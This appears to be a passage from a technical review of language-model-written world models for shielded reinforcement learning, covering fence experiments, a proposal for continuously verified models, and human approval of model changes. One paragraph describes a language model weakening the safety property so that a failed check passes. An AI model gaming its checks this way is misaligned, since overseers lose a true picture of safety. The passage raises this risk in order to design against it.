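Aguilar Martín measures the loss on a scale where 0 means the planner does as well as one with the true equations and 1 means only as well as random actions. In the cart task, the fence reduced the loss from 1.03 to 0.29 when the wall was at position 2, and from 0.98 to 0.81 when it was at position 10. The benefit is smaller for the distant wall because the cart takes about 29 of its 80 steps to reach it. For the pendulum, the loss fell from about 1 to between 0.11 and 0.21.

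In both tasks, one contact per episode was enough. On a line, a single fence separates the cart from everything beyond it. In a plane, however, the object can go around a fence and touch the same sticky patch elsewhere. If the patch is a circle of radius 1 and each fence covers everything within 0.5 of a contact, up to 12 contacts could each reveal a new part of the boundary.

The limit grows quickly with the dimension of the hidden boundary. If the boundary has diameter D and dimension *p*, and each fence covers a distance ε, the number of separate fences is at most proportional to:

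```
(2D / ε)^p
```

With D ten times as large as ε, this expression is 1 for a point, 20 for a curve and 400 for a surface. It gives a worst case, and the experiments tested only points and curves. In the experiments with two sticky patches, the planner never needed more than six separate fences in an episode, although the theoretical limit was 24. The formula doesn't limit repeated contacts at the same place, and one episode had 24 in a row.

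The repetition happened because the object was so close to a fence that the planner cut off every route at the first step. It then chose the route that ended furthest from the fence, regardless of whether that route led around the patch or through it. With the patches furthest away, seven of 20 episodes ended with the object stuck. Aguilar Martín suggests accounting for the direction away from the patch, but hasn't tested this.

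In these tasks, the agent loses time and reward when it hits a hidden boundary. If the boundary were the edge of a drop, the agent would fall on first contact. The method therefore suits walls and sticky floors much better than hazards the agent can't survive.

### More examples or better rules

Failed predictions can serve as new examples for the language model, or a person can respond to them by completing the written rules. The evidence favours completing the rules when someone can find the missing ones. The language models usually inferred a missing wall from examples, but never recovered the circular patches or the board-game rule. In the cart task, all 40 programs generated from a description that included the wall were exact on the first attempt.

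An alarm is a good reason to inspect the place where it occurred. Someone who finds ice in cell 3 can add it to the description and use the recorded slide to test the new program. If nobody can explain the failure, widening the margin or permanently blocking the move is safer than adopting a rule guessed by the language model.

### A proposal for continuous learning and verification

Delgrange proposes to make these repairs part of the agent's normal operation. His "foundation world models" would persist across tasks, combine verified parts, and include estimates of their reliability. The verifier would track the confidence level of each guarantee. If that level fell too low, the verifier could reject a new policy, request more data, or have the model revised.

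Delgrange illustrates this with a delivery robot in a warehouse. The robot trains mostly in the main corridor, then finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified because the model is based on too little experience of that route, whereas an ordinary synthesized program gives no such warning.

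Parts of this plan already exist. Researchers have learned world models with measurable errors, combined verified local controllers into larger ones, and developed *safe policy improvement*, which accepts a new policy only if it is better under every model consistent with the data. This method resembles Fulton and Platzer's use of several candidate models, but it has worked mainly with fixed data sets and small tables of states. Recent theory extends it to neural networks, though Delgrange notes that there are still no practical algorithms that use the world model to act.

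The complete loop, in which a language model writes and revises PRISM programs while the agent works, is still a plan. Delgrange's paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and reports no experiments. He expects inconsistent programs, slow verification and errors that accumulate as models and specifications drift. Current estimates of model error often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment, neither of which is available to an agent that keeps learning.

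The language model would also revise the specification. When a corridor is blocked, it might reasonably change the robot's route requirements. But if it can also weaken the safety property, a failed check can turn into a pass without the robot becoming any safer. The language model should therefore not be able to edit the safety property.

### Who approves a changed model

The system can make some changes to the model without waiting for a person. If a change only adds possible outcomes, the new shield never permits an action that the old shield blocked. The system could therefore add the slide from cell 3 as soon as the robot observed it, while keeping cell 4 as a possible outcome. It would still need to check that the current state has a safe action.

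A change to the world model that removes a possible outcome or narrows a margin can lead the shield to allow dangerous actions, so it makes sense to require approval. The reviewer should know the real environment and be free to reject a change even if it would improve the agent's performance. Whoever is responsible for the consequences of an accident should decide any change to the safety property or the accepted accident risk.

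Fulton and Platzer give a reason for keeping models readable: engineers need to understand a synthesized model to know which safety properties the system does and doesn't have. A comparison of two program versions can show a reviewer exactly which rule has changed:

```diff
- return cell + 1
+ return DROP if cell == 3 else cell + 1    # ice in cell 3
```

For a small program, a tool can also list the changes in behaviour. Here, one of the 18 transitions changed, and the shield now blocks "right" in cell 3. The list is especially useful when the language model rewrites the whole file, as in *PatchWorld*, because many lines may change while the behaviour stays nearly the same.

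One of Aguilar Martín's programs shows the kind of mistake that a reader could catch. After some collisions with a wall at position 4, the language model added a rule of this form:

```diff
+ if abs(x - 4.0) <= 0.15 and abs(v) <= 2.5:
+     x, v = 4.0, 0.0
```

The rule stops the cart only if it is close to the wall and moving slowly. A reviewer would probably ask why a faster cart should pass through the wall. The acceptance test rejected this program without a reviewer, but some programs passed their tests despite including a second pendulum stop that the real pendulum doesn't have. A reviewer could have asked which observation supported the second stop, but a stop on each side looks plausible, and someone who didn't know the real pendulum might have approved it.

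Automated review can prepare these questions. In *OPINE-World*, an independent critic examines programs that already reproduce all the recorded transitions. It looks for missing interactions, unsupported generalizations and constants that fit only one layout. If the recordings can't settle a concern, the system keeps it as an open hypothesis and proposes an action to test it. For a safety review, a person would have to decide whether that test is too dangerous to run.

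These examples show what human reviewers can see when a change is readable, but they don't measure how often reviewers catch unsafe changes. Comparing versions also can't reveal a rule that both lack, so the reviewer needs a list of the moves that the shield permits but nobody has observed. On the track, that list would include "right" in cell 3 until someone tested that move or found the ice.
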